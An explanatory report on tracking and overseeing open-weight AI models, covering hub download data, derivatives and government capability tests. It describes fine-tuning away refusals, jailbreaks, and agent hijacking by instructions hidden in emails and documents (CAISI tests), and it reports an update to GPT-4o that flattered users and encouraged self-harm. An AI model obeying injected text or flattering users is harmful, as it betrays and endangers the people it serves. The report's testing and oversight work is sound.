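# Tracking and overseeing the capabilities of open-weight AI models and agents

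## Open-weight models and agents, and why they are hard to watch

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI have all published such models, and people run them to draft text, write code and operate other software. A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls, and users reach it only through an app or a programming interface. Open-weight models are harder to oversee because their developers cannot see what people do with downloaded copies. This matters more as the models become more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by experts from many countries, estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year.

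### Weights, copies and agents

Weights are numbers, and a large model has billions of them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour by adjusting how much priority it gives to different parts of its input. Training finds these numbers by trial and correction over vast amounts of text, and developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a file that costs almost nothing to copy, and anyone who has it needs only freely available software and suitable chips to run the model.

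People often call such models "open source", usually wrongly, because most developers who publish weights keep the training data and training code private. Some, like Meta with its Llama models, also attach restrictive licences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes levels of access that range from models no outsider can use, through chat apps and programming interfaces, to downloadable weights, and finally to weights, data and code free of any restriction. For tracking use, the level that matters most is the one where weights can be downloaded. A licence may forbid certain uses after that point, but it is hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence.

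Anyone who downloads a model can change it. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller dataset, such as medical notes or text in a language the developer neglected. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which makes the weights less precise but lets the model fit on cheaper hardware. Merging blends the weights of two or more models. A model made in any of these ways is called a derivative.

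On its own, a language model only takes in text and produces text. To make an agent, a programmer connects the model to software that carries out its outputs as commands (open this page, run this program, send this message) and feeds the results back so the model can choose the next step. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) grades the autonomy of such systems from 0 to 4. At level 0, the system only answers prompts. At level 2, it works through a plan of several steps with human checkpoints, and at level 4, it can acquire resources, start further agents or modify its own deployment. The same weights can be used at several of these levels, depending on the surrounding software and the permissions its owner grants, neither of which has to come from the model's developer.

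### Following one model

Suppose a company trains a model called Heron, with 30 billion weights. Until release, the company knows where every copy is and can read the record of everything anyone has asked it. The company then uploads the weights to a model hub, a website that stores and distributes model files, such as Hugging Face or ModelScope. (Public hubs hold millions of models, a large share of them derivatives of comparatively few originals, as Toh and Jain note.)

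Once a model is on the hub, Hugging Face has more information about its downloads than the company that published it. Hugging Face's servers receive each file request along with the internet address it came from, and the site uses those addresses to avoid counting one person's download of a dataset several times, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*. Through Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, the company can get a daily count of downloads for each repository, which includes repeat downloads by the same user, and can buy anonymised logs of individual requests. Hugging Face counts requests on its own servers and collects nothing from the user's machine, according to its *Models Download Stats*, so a copy that someone deletes the same afternoon counts the same as one that goes on to serve a thousand people. A company that wants to know who downloads its model can "gate" it, so that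 people must request access first. For gated datasets, they must share a username and an email address with the author, according to Hugging Face's *Gated datasets*. But someone who has obtained a file this way can pass it on to people who never requested access.

A hobbyist downloads Heron, fine-tunes it until it stops refusing requests, and quantises the result, storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. This shrinks the model from about 60 gigabytes, far too much for the memory of a home graphics card, to about 15, which a high-end gaming card can hold. She uploads this version under a new name. Visitors to the hub can see the new file and whatever description she wrote. Heron's developer receives no notice and, unless she names the original, may never connect the two. Others can then modify her version in the same way, and Toh and Jain observe that attribution and accountability weaken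 with each round.

If a stranger runs the compressed copy on his own computer, perhaps with the internet switched off, nobody else sees his prompts or the answers. If he rents a server, the cloud company knows who pays for it, but ordinarily not which model he runs on it. He could also use an inference provider, a company that runs models and sells access to them. The provider handles every prompt and could log and filter them much as the operator of a closed model does, but those logs belong to the provider. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models, cites the finding that developers do not know how people use their models unless a deployer collects that information and shares it.

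Finally he builds an agent by connecting the model to a web browser and an email account and setting it a task. The websites register a visitor and the email company carries some messages, but neither can reliably detect that the activity comes from a derivative of Heron. Rao and colleagues found from workshops with practitioners that identifiers for agents, which would show other systems what each agent is, are not yet standard or mature.

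### What the operator of a closed service can do

If the company had kept Heron on its own servers, it could have seen the whole chain and would have had several ways to intervene.

| | Operator of a closed service | Developer of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Has account details; can check who customers are | Has download counts; has names only if it gates the model |
| Prompts and answers | Can log, scan and filter them | Sees none, except on a service it runs itself |
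| Modifications | Can inspect fine-tuning done through its own interface | Sees only derivatives that others publish, and recognises only some |
| Misuse | Can slow down, suspend or ban an account | Can ask a hub or an inference provider to act |
| Faults found later | One repair reaches every user | Can publish a new version, which users may ignore |
| Withdrawal | Can switch the model off or restore an earlier one | Can take down its own upload; existing copies keep working |

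*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the last rows with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. A few months later OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month when the paper was written. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have issued a corrected version but could not have withdrawn the copies people had already downloaded.

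The table slightly overstates how visible the use of closed models is. An operator can read a prompt and still misjudge its purpose, and it learns even less when people use the model through another firm's product. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI, notes that closed providers have only a narrow view of what their models end up doing. Operators also don't have to disclose what they know, so the use of a closed model may be visible to only one company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites a 2024 transparency index in which developers scored 15% on average for disclosing the downstream impact of their models, their lowest score in any area.

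Open-weight developers can still learn something about how their models are used by studying patterns of abuse on comparable hosted models, watching the derivatives that appear on public hubs, and exchanging warnings and incident reports with others. Tse and colleagues recommend all three measures but concede that they "do not close the visibility gap".

### Why release is final, and why developers release anyway

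Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot take them back. A hub can delete the files, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a real barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person will look for a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British counterpart of CAISI, likewise judges in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (August 2025) that halting downloads slows the spread but does not reverse it. AISI suggests that a developer who pulls a harmful model should also offer a safer replacement, so that the old one falls out of use sooner. National borders do little to contain the copies, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern.

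Open-weight models also have benefits that closed models cannot easily match. A hospital can run one on its own machines, so that patient records never leave the building. Researchers can also study its internal workings. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the American developer Thinking Machines, says that researchers used open weights to discover how shallow the safety training of current models is, since a model's refusal of harmful requests can depend on a single pattern in its internal activity. Thinking Machines publishes its own weights, so it has an interest in the matter, but Casper and colleagues, who write mostly about the risks, also credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier (the most capable models of its time).

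Open weights also limit the power of the few organisations that can afford to train a leading model. Without open weights, everyone else must accept those organisations' terms and prices. With them, a small firm, a university or the speakers of a minority language can adapt a strong model without asking permission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that such benefits may outweigh the added risk for models not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

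Heron's developer cannot see what people do with the model on their own computers. This keeps the hospital's records private, but it also hides a fraudster who runs Heron at home. Any scheme that restored a full view of use would take away this privacy, which is one of the main reasons for wanting open weights. Oversight therefore has to rely on partial evidence, by choice as well as by necessity.

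### How far control has spread

The gaps in the evidence depend on how many parties have worked on the model before it is used. In the simplest case, one developer publishes a model and many people run it unchanged. Nobody can monitor all of them, but they all use the same weights, so a test result applies to every copy. One organisation can also answer questions about the model, issue warnings and improve its next release.

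Oversight becomes harder once many people modify the model and pass it on, as the hobbyist did with Heron. A safety test of the original doesn't establish whether the modified versions are safe, and nobody has to test those before use. Casper and colleagues point out that successive modifications often take place in different jurisdictions, which makes it difficult to say who should be held responsible for a harm. A model can also be built partly from another model's output, without copying its weights. Axios reported in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) that Thinking Machines used text and other data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in the final phase of training its model Inkling. Inkling's weights were then posted on Hugging Face for others to modify.

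Control is most dispersed when many parties train or run a system together over the internet, each contributing some of the computers and none operating the whole. An official who wanted the network's logs, or wanted it shut down, would have no single company to contact.

### What a monitor needs to find out

Anyone who tries to keep watch over open-weight models, whether a government institute, a developer or an academic group, has four questions to answer.

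- **Which models exist?** Hubs make much of this public, and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, counted that in favour of open models in an explainer from early 2024. Copies that people fine-tune and keep to themselves appear in no catalogue. For each model that does turn up, a monitor also needs its provenance, meaning where it came from and what people have done to it since.
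- **What can they do?** Here openness helps. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it without permission, and can even fine-tune it to learn the worst that others might get out of it, whereas the operator of a closed model decides who tests it and how deeply. The result, though, applies to the version tested.
- **Where do they run?** The answer determines who could intervene: a cloud company, an inference provider, the authorities of some country, or, for a computer at home, hardly anyone.
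- **What do people use them for?** A novelist and a fraudster may run the same file on the same graphics card. Only their prompts, or the consequences, tell them apart.

Answering one of these questions seldom answers another. Three million downloads a month show that a model is popular, but not whether people are running it in hospitals or in fraud rings. Police who seize a fraudster's computer may learn exactly what he did with a model but still not know whose model it was.

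## What download and catalogue data show

Most of what outsiders know about the open-weight ecosystem comes from the records that model hubs publish about the models they store. Hugging Face, the largest hub, held more than three million public models at the end of November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's latest survey of its own site. Researchers use such records to work out who makes the models, which ones people build on and how much developers disclose. But the records mostly track copying and publishing, and provide only indirect evidence of use. Studies of Hugging Face have put the Chinese share of downloads between 17% and 56%, depending on which models and downloads they counted.

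### The records

The usual measure is the download count, which includes requests from programs as well as people (Lambert and Brand, 2026, *The ATOM Report*). Each model's page shows the count for the past 30 days. Anyone who wants a longer history has to save the figures daily, as Lambert and Brand have done since July 2025, or get older ones from Hugging Face.

Whoever uploads a derivative can add a tag naming its parent. If the hobbyist who compressed Heron tags her version with Heron's name, a researcher's program will count it among Heron's derivatives; otherwise the program will miss it, unless someone infers the parent from the weights. The tag is part of the model card, a text file that accompanies the weights. The card has a header for software to read and a body where the developer can describe the training data, intended uses and known faults.

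Researchers look for evidence of use in data from inference marketplaces such as OpenRouter, which route customers' requests to many inference providers and count the tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) each model processes. Token counts reflect actual use, but only the use that goes through that marketplace.

Most models on Hugging Face are rarely downloaded. In the platform's summer 2026 survey, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. Likes were also rare in *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which collected all 2,669,509 public model repositories in February 2026. The study excluded repositories less than six months old and those under 300 mebibytes, which often held no model files. Of the 967,002 that remained,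 only 66,909 had two or more likes.

A monitor could therefore cover nearly all downloads by watching some 45,000 repositories. That number is manageable, but a model that one criminal group had fine-tuned for its own use would be among the millions of unwatched repositories, if it appeared on the hub at all. AI agents are also adding to the catalogue. 凤凰网 reports that about one in seven new repositories in September 2026 came from software that identified itself as an AI agent, a figure that excludes agents that don't identify themselves.

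### How Chinese models took the lead

Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 mainstream text-generating models released since ChatGPT, rather than the whole hub. They left out image generators and small models that only classify or index text. Hugging Face gave them monthly counts for six leading developers from November 2023 to July 2025, and their own program has recorded all public models daily since then. They assigned each model to China, the United States or Europe by where its developer is headquartered.

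Europe led in downloads at first, thanks to the French company Mistral, and then Meta's Llama 3 put the United States ahead. Chinese models passed American ones in late July 2025. By March 2026 they had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, against 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had 942 million, about twice as many as Llama. Over the preceding year the Chinese total had grown nearly twelvefold and the American one fourfold.

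Lambert and Brand removed abnormal daily spikes from the download data up to July 2025, but not from later months. Any spikes since then would exaggerate growth in the months when the Chinese lead widened. This is unlikely to explain the lead, because Chinese models also gained share on two other measures. Models derived from Chinese ones made up 70% of new derivatives in February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023. On OpenRouter, the Chinese share of tokens processed by open models rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026.

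Token shares can also mislead, because OpenRouter supplied figures only for the ten most-used open models each month. A developer whose customers are spread across many models can therefore be missing from the data. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August because no Llama model made the top ten, but some customers may well have kept using Llama models.

*The ATOM Report* also gives two different download totals, 2.04 billion and "over 3 billion". The smaller is the sum of the three regional series, which start from the filtered history. The larger covers all roughly 1,500 models from November 2023 to March 2026. Lambert and Brand do not reconcile the two. Filtering probably accounts for much of the gap. The older history may too, because it covers only six developers. The regional comparison uses the smaller figure.

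### One hub, several answers

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's internal download history from June 2020 to August 2025, which outsiders cannot collect. Several of its authors work at the company. The study counts one download per user per day, so a script that fetches the same model a thousand times in a day counts once. It excludes models with fewer than 200 downloads, leaving 851,000 of 1.88 million models, which account for 97.6% of all downloads, about 2.2 billion.

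Even then, old models looked implausibly popular. Longpre and colleagues traced this to software that keeps downloading them although hardly anyone uses them. For example, vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, downloads an old model called OPT-125M in its automated tests. To exclude such traffic, they limited many of their analyses to downloads of models less than a year old.

On this count, Chinese developers had 17.1% of recent downloads and American ones 15.8%. Both shares are far below those in *The ATOM Report*, partly because the study covers every kind of model and partly because this ranking credits whoever uploaded the file. Unaffiliated individuals had 33.8%. The largest single uploader, with 16.4%, was lmstudio-community, an account that repackages other developers' models so that they run more efficiently. Downloads of a Qwen model from this account do not count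 towards China's share.

The team also released its data and runs a public dashboard that tracks the same trends. The dashboard uses Hugging Face's public download counts, which include repeat downloads. The Decoder reproduced the dashboard's figures for 2025, which show 2.7 billion downloads for Chinese models alone. That is more than the deduplicated history contains for all models over five years.

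| Count | What it covers | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues, paper | All kinds of model created August 2024 to August 2025; one download per user per day | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Longpre and colleagues, dashboard | Downloads in 2025 of models under a year old; repeats included | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models, cumulative to March 2026 | 56% | 36% |

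Hugging Face's spring survey (2026) gave another figure, 41% for Chinese models over the past year. All these counts put China ahead, but they differ on the size of the lead, so a policymaker who quotes one of the percentages without defining it conveys little.

Developers' shares change again when downloads are credited to the original model. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026) used parent tags to trace models back to their originals and attributed 51% of language-model downloads in September 2026 to Qwen. Copies uploaded by other accounts made up 38% of Qwen's downloads and 70% of Mistral's. The Stochastic Parrot is a machine-written site and so a weak source for exact numbers, but the size of the effect is consistent with what Longpre and colleagues found about repackaging.

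Companies also choose which counts to report. In August 2026, Alibaba announced more than 3 billion Qwen downloads. Rai's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) gave this as the total for the past six months, while CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) gave it as the cumulative total across all platforms, including the Chinese hub ModelScope. Hugging Face counted about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads on its own site in 2026. Some of the difference must come from other hubs, but nobody can calculate how much without knowing which period Alibaba's figure covers.

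Counts of Qwen derivatives vary in the same way. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000, while Hugging Face's summer survey, quoted by Constellation Research, found 151,448 on the hub. The survey also found that 180 to 210 were being added each day, which is consistent with the roughly 170,000 in the hub's autumn survey. Alibaba may be including derivatives on other platforms. Lambert and Brand would count fewer still, because they exclude copies merely repackaged for home computers and derivatives with five or fewer downloads.

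### Who a regulator would have to reach

Longpre and colleagues examined whether a few developers dominate. One of their measures is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all suppliers' market shares. The index is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 when two developers each have half the downloads, and 0.01 when a hundred developers each have 1%.

The concentration index was highest before late 2022, when Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40% and 60% of downloads. It fell after the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that thousands of hobbyists adapted to particular artistic styles. Companies' share of downloads dropped from about 70% before 2022 to 37% in 2025, while unaffiliated individuals' share rose from 17% to 39%. In 2025 concentration began to rise again as DeepSeek and Qwen together took 14% of recent downloads.

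Many downloads now come from repackagers rather than from the developers who trained the models. Three repackagers, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. People who get a model from a repackager receive the developer's corrections only if the repackager adopts them. An official who wanted to warn users would therefore do well to contact these three accounts as well as the original developers. Gating offers little help in reaching users, because gated models made up only about 3.6% of downloads in 2025.

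### What developers disclose about training data

The hub's own records are often incomplete, so Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators to read the model cards and accompanying papers for the 200 most downloaded models of every week, 2,875 models in all. Up to 2022, 79.3% of downloads went to models whose training data the developer had named and made available. That share fell to 58.5% in 2023, 53.5% in 2024 and about 39% in 2025. Over the same period, the share of downloads going to models with no information about their training data rose from 9.8% to 43.1%.

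These are shares of downloads, so they can fall without any developer becoming more secretive. In 2022 people mostly downloaded small models for classifying and indexing text, such as Google's BERT, whose training data is public. By 2025 many had moved to large generative models whose developers don't disclose their training data. The annotators also judged a derivative model only by the data used to adapt it. A fine-tuned model with a public dataset therefore counts as transparent even if the original model's training data is secret, so the true share of models with fully public training data may be lower than 39%.

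Later checks had similar results. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Some releases still disclose more than others. According to Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026), Nvidia's Nemotron models come with much of their training data but not all. About half of the leading models on Hugging Face also don't disclose the hardware they were trained on, according to 凤凰网, so anyone estimating their training compute has to do it without that information.

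Wu and colleagues found that popular models had longer model cards, more code examples and more links to papers than unpopular ones. Their study cannot establish whether good cards attract users or well-staffed developers write more. Either way, a monitor who relies on cards will learn least about unpopular models.

### Why popularity is a poor guide to capability

Most downloads are of small models. In *The ATOM Report*, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of downloads. 华尔街见闻 reports that, among all Hugging Face models of known size, those under 1 billion parameters have 83% of all-time downloads and those over 100 billion have 1%. Yet frontier developers mostly build very large models. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models were downloaded 32.9 million times, about as many as all models from Zhipu AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot AI, Nvidia and OpenAI combined.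 By May, Qwen3-0.6B had 108 million total downloads, while DeepSeek-R1, which is more than a thousand times larger, had 24.8 million.

Download counts overstate the use of small models, because programmers often load them in automated tests, where any model will do and a small one takes little computing power. The counts understate the use of large models, because one download can serve a whole company and cloud companies keep copies for their customers. Finding the copies in use takes other methods, such as internet scans.

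Download counts can miss a sudden rise in a model's use. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters, in December 2025. By January it was processing 27.2% of the tokens in OpenRouter's figures for open models, with no comparable rise in downloads. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter because its customers and selection of models are limited, and because it favours models that people cannot easily reach elsewhere. Those are good reasons not to rank the whole ecosystem by OpenRouter's figures, but in this case they were better than downloads for spotting a large model that had suddenly found users.

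Wu and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.36 between likes and monthly downloads (1 would mean identical rankings), so the models people like are often not the ones their software downloads. In Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, Lambert and Brand's firm said the United States might again have the smartest open models in 2026 while people used them far less.

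To correct for size and age, Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM. It compares a model with others of similar size at the same number of days after release:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

Here D is the number of downloads of model m in the t days after its release, and C₁₀ is the tenth-highest download count at that age among twenty leading models in the same size class, b. There are seven size classes and seven checkpoints, from 7 to 365 days after release. The score uses the tenth-highest count instead of the average because one very popular model can raise the average about tenfold. A score above 1 means that the model has more downloads than C₁₀.

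Qwen3.5-4B had 166,000 downloads after a week. The reference figure for models of 1 to 5 billion parameters was 24,000, so its RAM score was about 7. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 429,000 downloads but scored 19, because large models rarely reach such numbers. RAM can therefore alert a monitor to a large model within days, while dozens of small models still have far more downloads.

Lambert and Brand update the download baseline for these scores every quarter. GLM-5, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 5.93 at seven days with 362,000 downloads. Its successor GLM-5.3 had a score of 3.39 with 410,100 downloads in September 2026, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a public catalogue that lists the scores beside token counts and test results. If both models belong to the same size class, the baseline roughly doubled between the two scores, so scores from different quarters should not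 be ranked together.

RAM still measures popularity, and only early popularity. DeepSeek V3.2 had 648,000 downloads after 90 days and a RAM score of 0.59, which put it among the disappointments. As of 23 May 2026, it had 16 million downloads and ranked fourth among models above 250 billion parameters in the same report's list of the most downloaded models. The increase could have come from thousands of new users or from a few automated pipelines, and the count would be the same.

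## Testing what open models can do

Testers measure what a model can do by giving it hard tasks and counting the ones it solves. Anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model this way, and the most detailed public results come from two government testers, AISI and CAISI. In their tests, the best open-weight models of spring and summer 2026 did about as well as closed models released four to eight months earlier. Governments track this capability lag to estimate how long defenders have before a new ability reaches people whom no company supervises. But the lag varies with the tests and is a poor guide to how fast any particular advance will spread.

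CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its duties include comparing American AI systems with those of "adversary" countries, which is why most of its published tests of open models are of Chinese ones.

### Running a downloaded model

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how such a test works. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, because tests run through Z.ai's service or another inference provider might have given different results. It chose the version with 8-bit weights, which Z.ai seems to serve to customers. CAISI also repeated two of Z.ai's published results, on a set of science questions and a mathematics competition, to check that neither a configuration error nor the quantisation had lowered the model's scores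 and made it look less dangerous than it is.

For most multi-step tasks, CAISI runs every model in the same simple agent program with the same token limit. On two of the tests, the limit was a million "weighted" tokens, where tokens the model writes count in full and tokens it reads count for much less. Without a common limit, a model that could work ten times longer than the others would look more capable than it is.

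Comparisons with closed models depend on the developers' cooperation. CAISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with their outer safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. When the nonprofit SaferAI compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.7, Opus refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark, while GLM-5.2 refused nothing, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A tester who counts refusals as failures will underrate the closed model and make the open model's lag look shorter.

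Hardware is also becoming an obstacle to testing. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Clark in *Import AI 465*, so its weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, has published a notice to find companies that could host open-weight models for the centre's tests, MeriTalk reported.

### From many tests to one score

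Benchmarks differ in difficulty, and not every model takes every benchmark, so an average of raw scores would mislead. CAISI instead adapts Item Response Theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the questions together. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

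If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has an even chance of solving it. CAISI looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the observed results. For GLM-5.2's overall score, it used results from 15 benchmarks and 35 models.

The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds equal e raised to the power θᵢ − δⱼ, so adding a fixed amount to a model's ability always multiplies its odds by the same factor. On the scale used in CAISI's charts, 400 points multiply the odds by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and solves the task 10 times in 11, or 91% of the time. A model 200 points higher has odds of about 3.16 to 1, since 3.16 is roughly the square root of ten, and solves it 76% of the time. If the weaker model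 solves a task only one time in ten, a model 400 points higher solves it 53% of the time.

CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times those of DeepSeek's model, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the tasks on which DeepSeek's model has an even chance. Benchmark averages differ less because a benchmark usually contains some tasks that both models solve and some that neither does. On a test of abstract reasoning, for example, DeepSeek's model solved 46% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 79%, about a fourfold difference in odds.

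CAISI converts the score into a lag by finding the earlier American model that performed about as well. For V4 Pro, that was GPT-5, released about eight months before. Strictly, this is a lag between countries, but it also serves as a lag between open and closed models because the strongest American models are closed and the strongest Chinese models that CAISI tested are open.

The statistical error in these scores is small. If GPT-5 scored near 800 and GPT-5.5 reached 1260 about eight months later, the American frontier rose by nearly 60 points a month, so V4 Pro's margin of ±28 points equals about two weeks of progress. The choice of tests can matter far more. CAISI gave equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), and different weights would have produced a different lag for a model that is strong in some and weak in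 others. A single score cannot show this unevenness, which is one reason CAISI also calculates a separate score for cyber.

### Developers' claims and unseen tests

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, models only about two months older. CAISI's results put it eight months behind. Much of the disagreement comes from which tests each side used, as a selection of CAISI's scores shows.

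| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond, public) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024, public) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench Verified, public) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Security puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond, public) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
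| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |

V4 Pro nearly keeps up on three of the public tests and falls well behind on the two whose tasks are not public. Developers may have tuned the model to well-known tests, or the answers may have leaked into its training data. Neither can fully explain the pattern, because the gap is just as wide on the security puzzles, which are also public. The older tests must also have become too easy to separate strong models. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it cannot have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look weak.

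Z.ai made a similar claim for GLM-5.2, placing its coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but it scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.6, which is older than both models in Z.ai's comparison, scored 60%. GLM-5.2 did no better on PortBench than V4 Pro had in the spring. GLM-5.2's overall score matched that of GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier.

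Z.ai had reported no benchmark results on hacking, safeguards or resistance to attack. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 thirty plainly malicious requests about cyberattacks, and it refused most of them, even when the testers used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw). It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models did. CAISI treats these figures as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone with the weights can also train it further to remove its refusals.

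CAISI also tried to hijack GLM-5.2 while it worked as an agent, by hiding instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents it had to read. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. CAISI also used a program that kept refining attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. These results may be more useful than the rest of the report to companies that want to build agents on open models.

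### Cyber tests in the summer of 2026

AISI had tested models privately since 2023. Its first survey of the field, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months but took that figure from outside data. In July 2026 it published a measurement of its own, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

Most of the study consisted of 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen were suitable for a technically minded novice, eight required ten or more years of experience, and the rest fell in between. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four difficulty levels as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. V4 Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI's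 unpublished tests of open models from January to September 2025 had found lags of six to ten months.

The other part was a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines, called The Last Ones. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The attacker begins with access to the network, and no defenders respond. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4 Pro and had never been a leading model for cyber.

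The open models were much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4 Pro. About 70 runs with V4 Pro would cost as much as one with Opus, although V4 Pro would not get as far in each. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so actual costs may differ.

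AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, which appeared on 16 July, but ran only some of their usual cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. The later steps take longer and demand more specialised knowledge, according to TechInformed, so the number of steps completed is not proportional to the work done.

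K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. The other nine must have ended around step 15 on average. For an attacker who can keep trying, the one success matters more than the average, but ten runs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. It could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to above 40%. The best closed models succeeded in six or seven runs out of ten. AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended business networks on its own once someone had given it initial access.

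They also used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. A model earns partial credit for each stage of turning a flaw into a working exploit. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any program on the target. The most capable models reached it in an average of 20 of the 41 cases. The percentage scores alone don't show this difference, which is probably the one that matters most to a defender.

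### Why the lags differ

Groups outside government have measured the lag too. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a general index of capability, and in October 2025 it found that the best open-weight models were three months behind on average. For models released since January 2026, it found an average lag of four months. Security researchers at Lyptus Research measured a lag of 5.7 months on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder.

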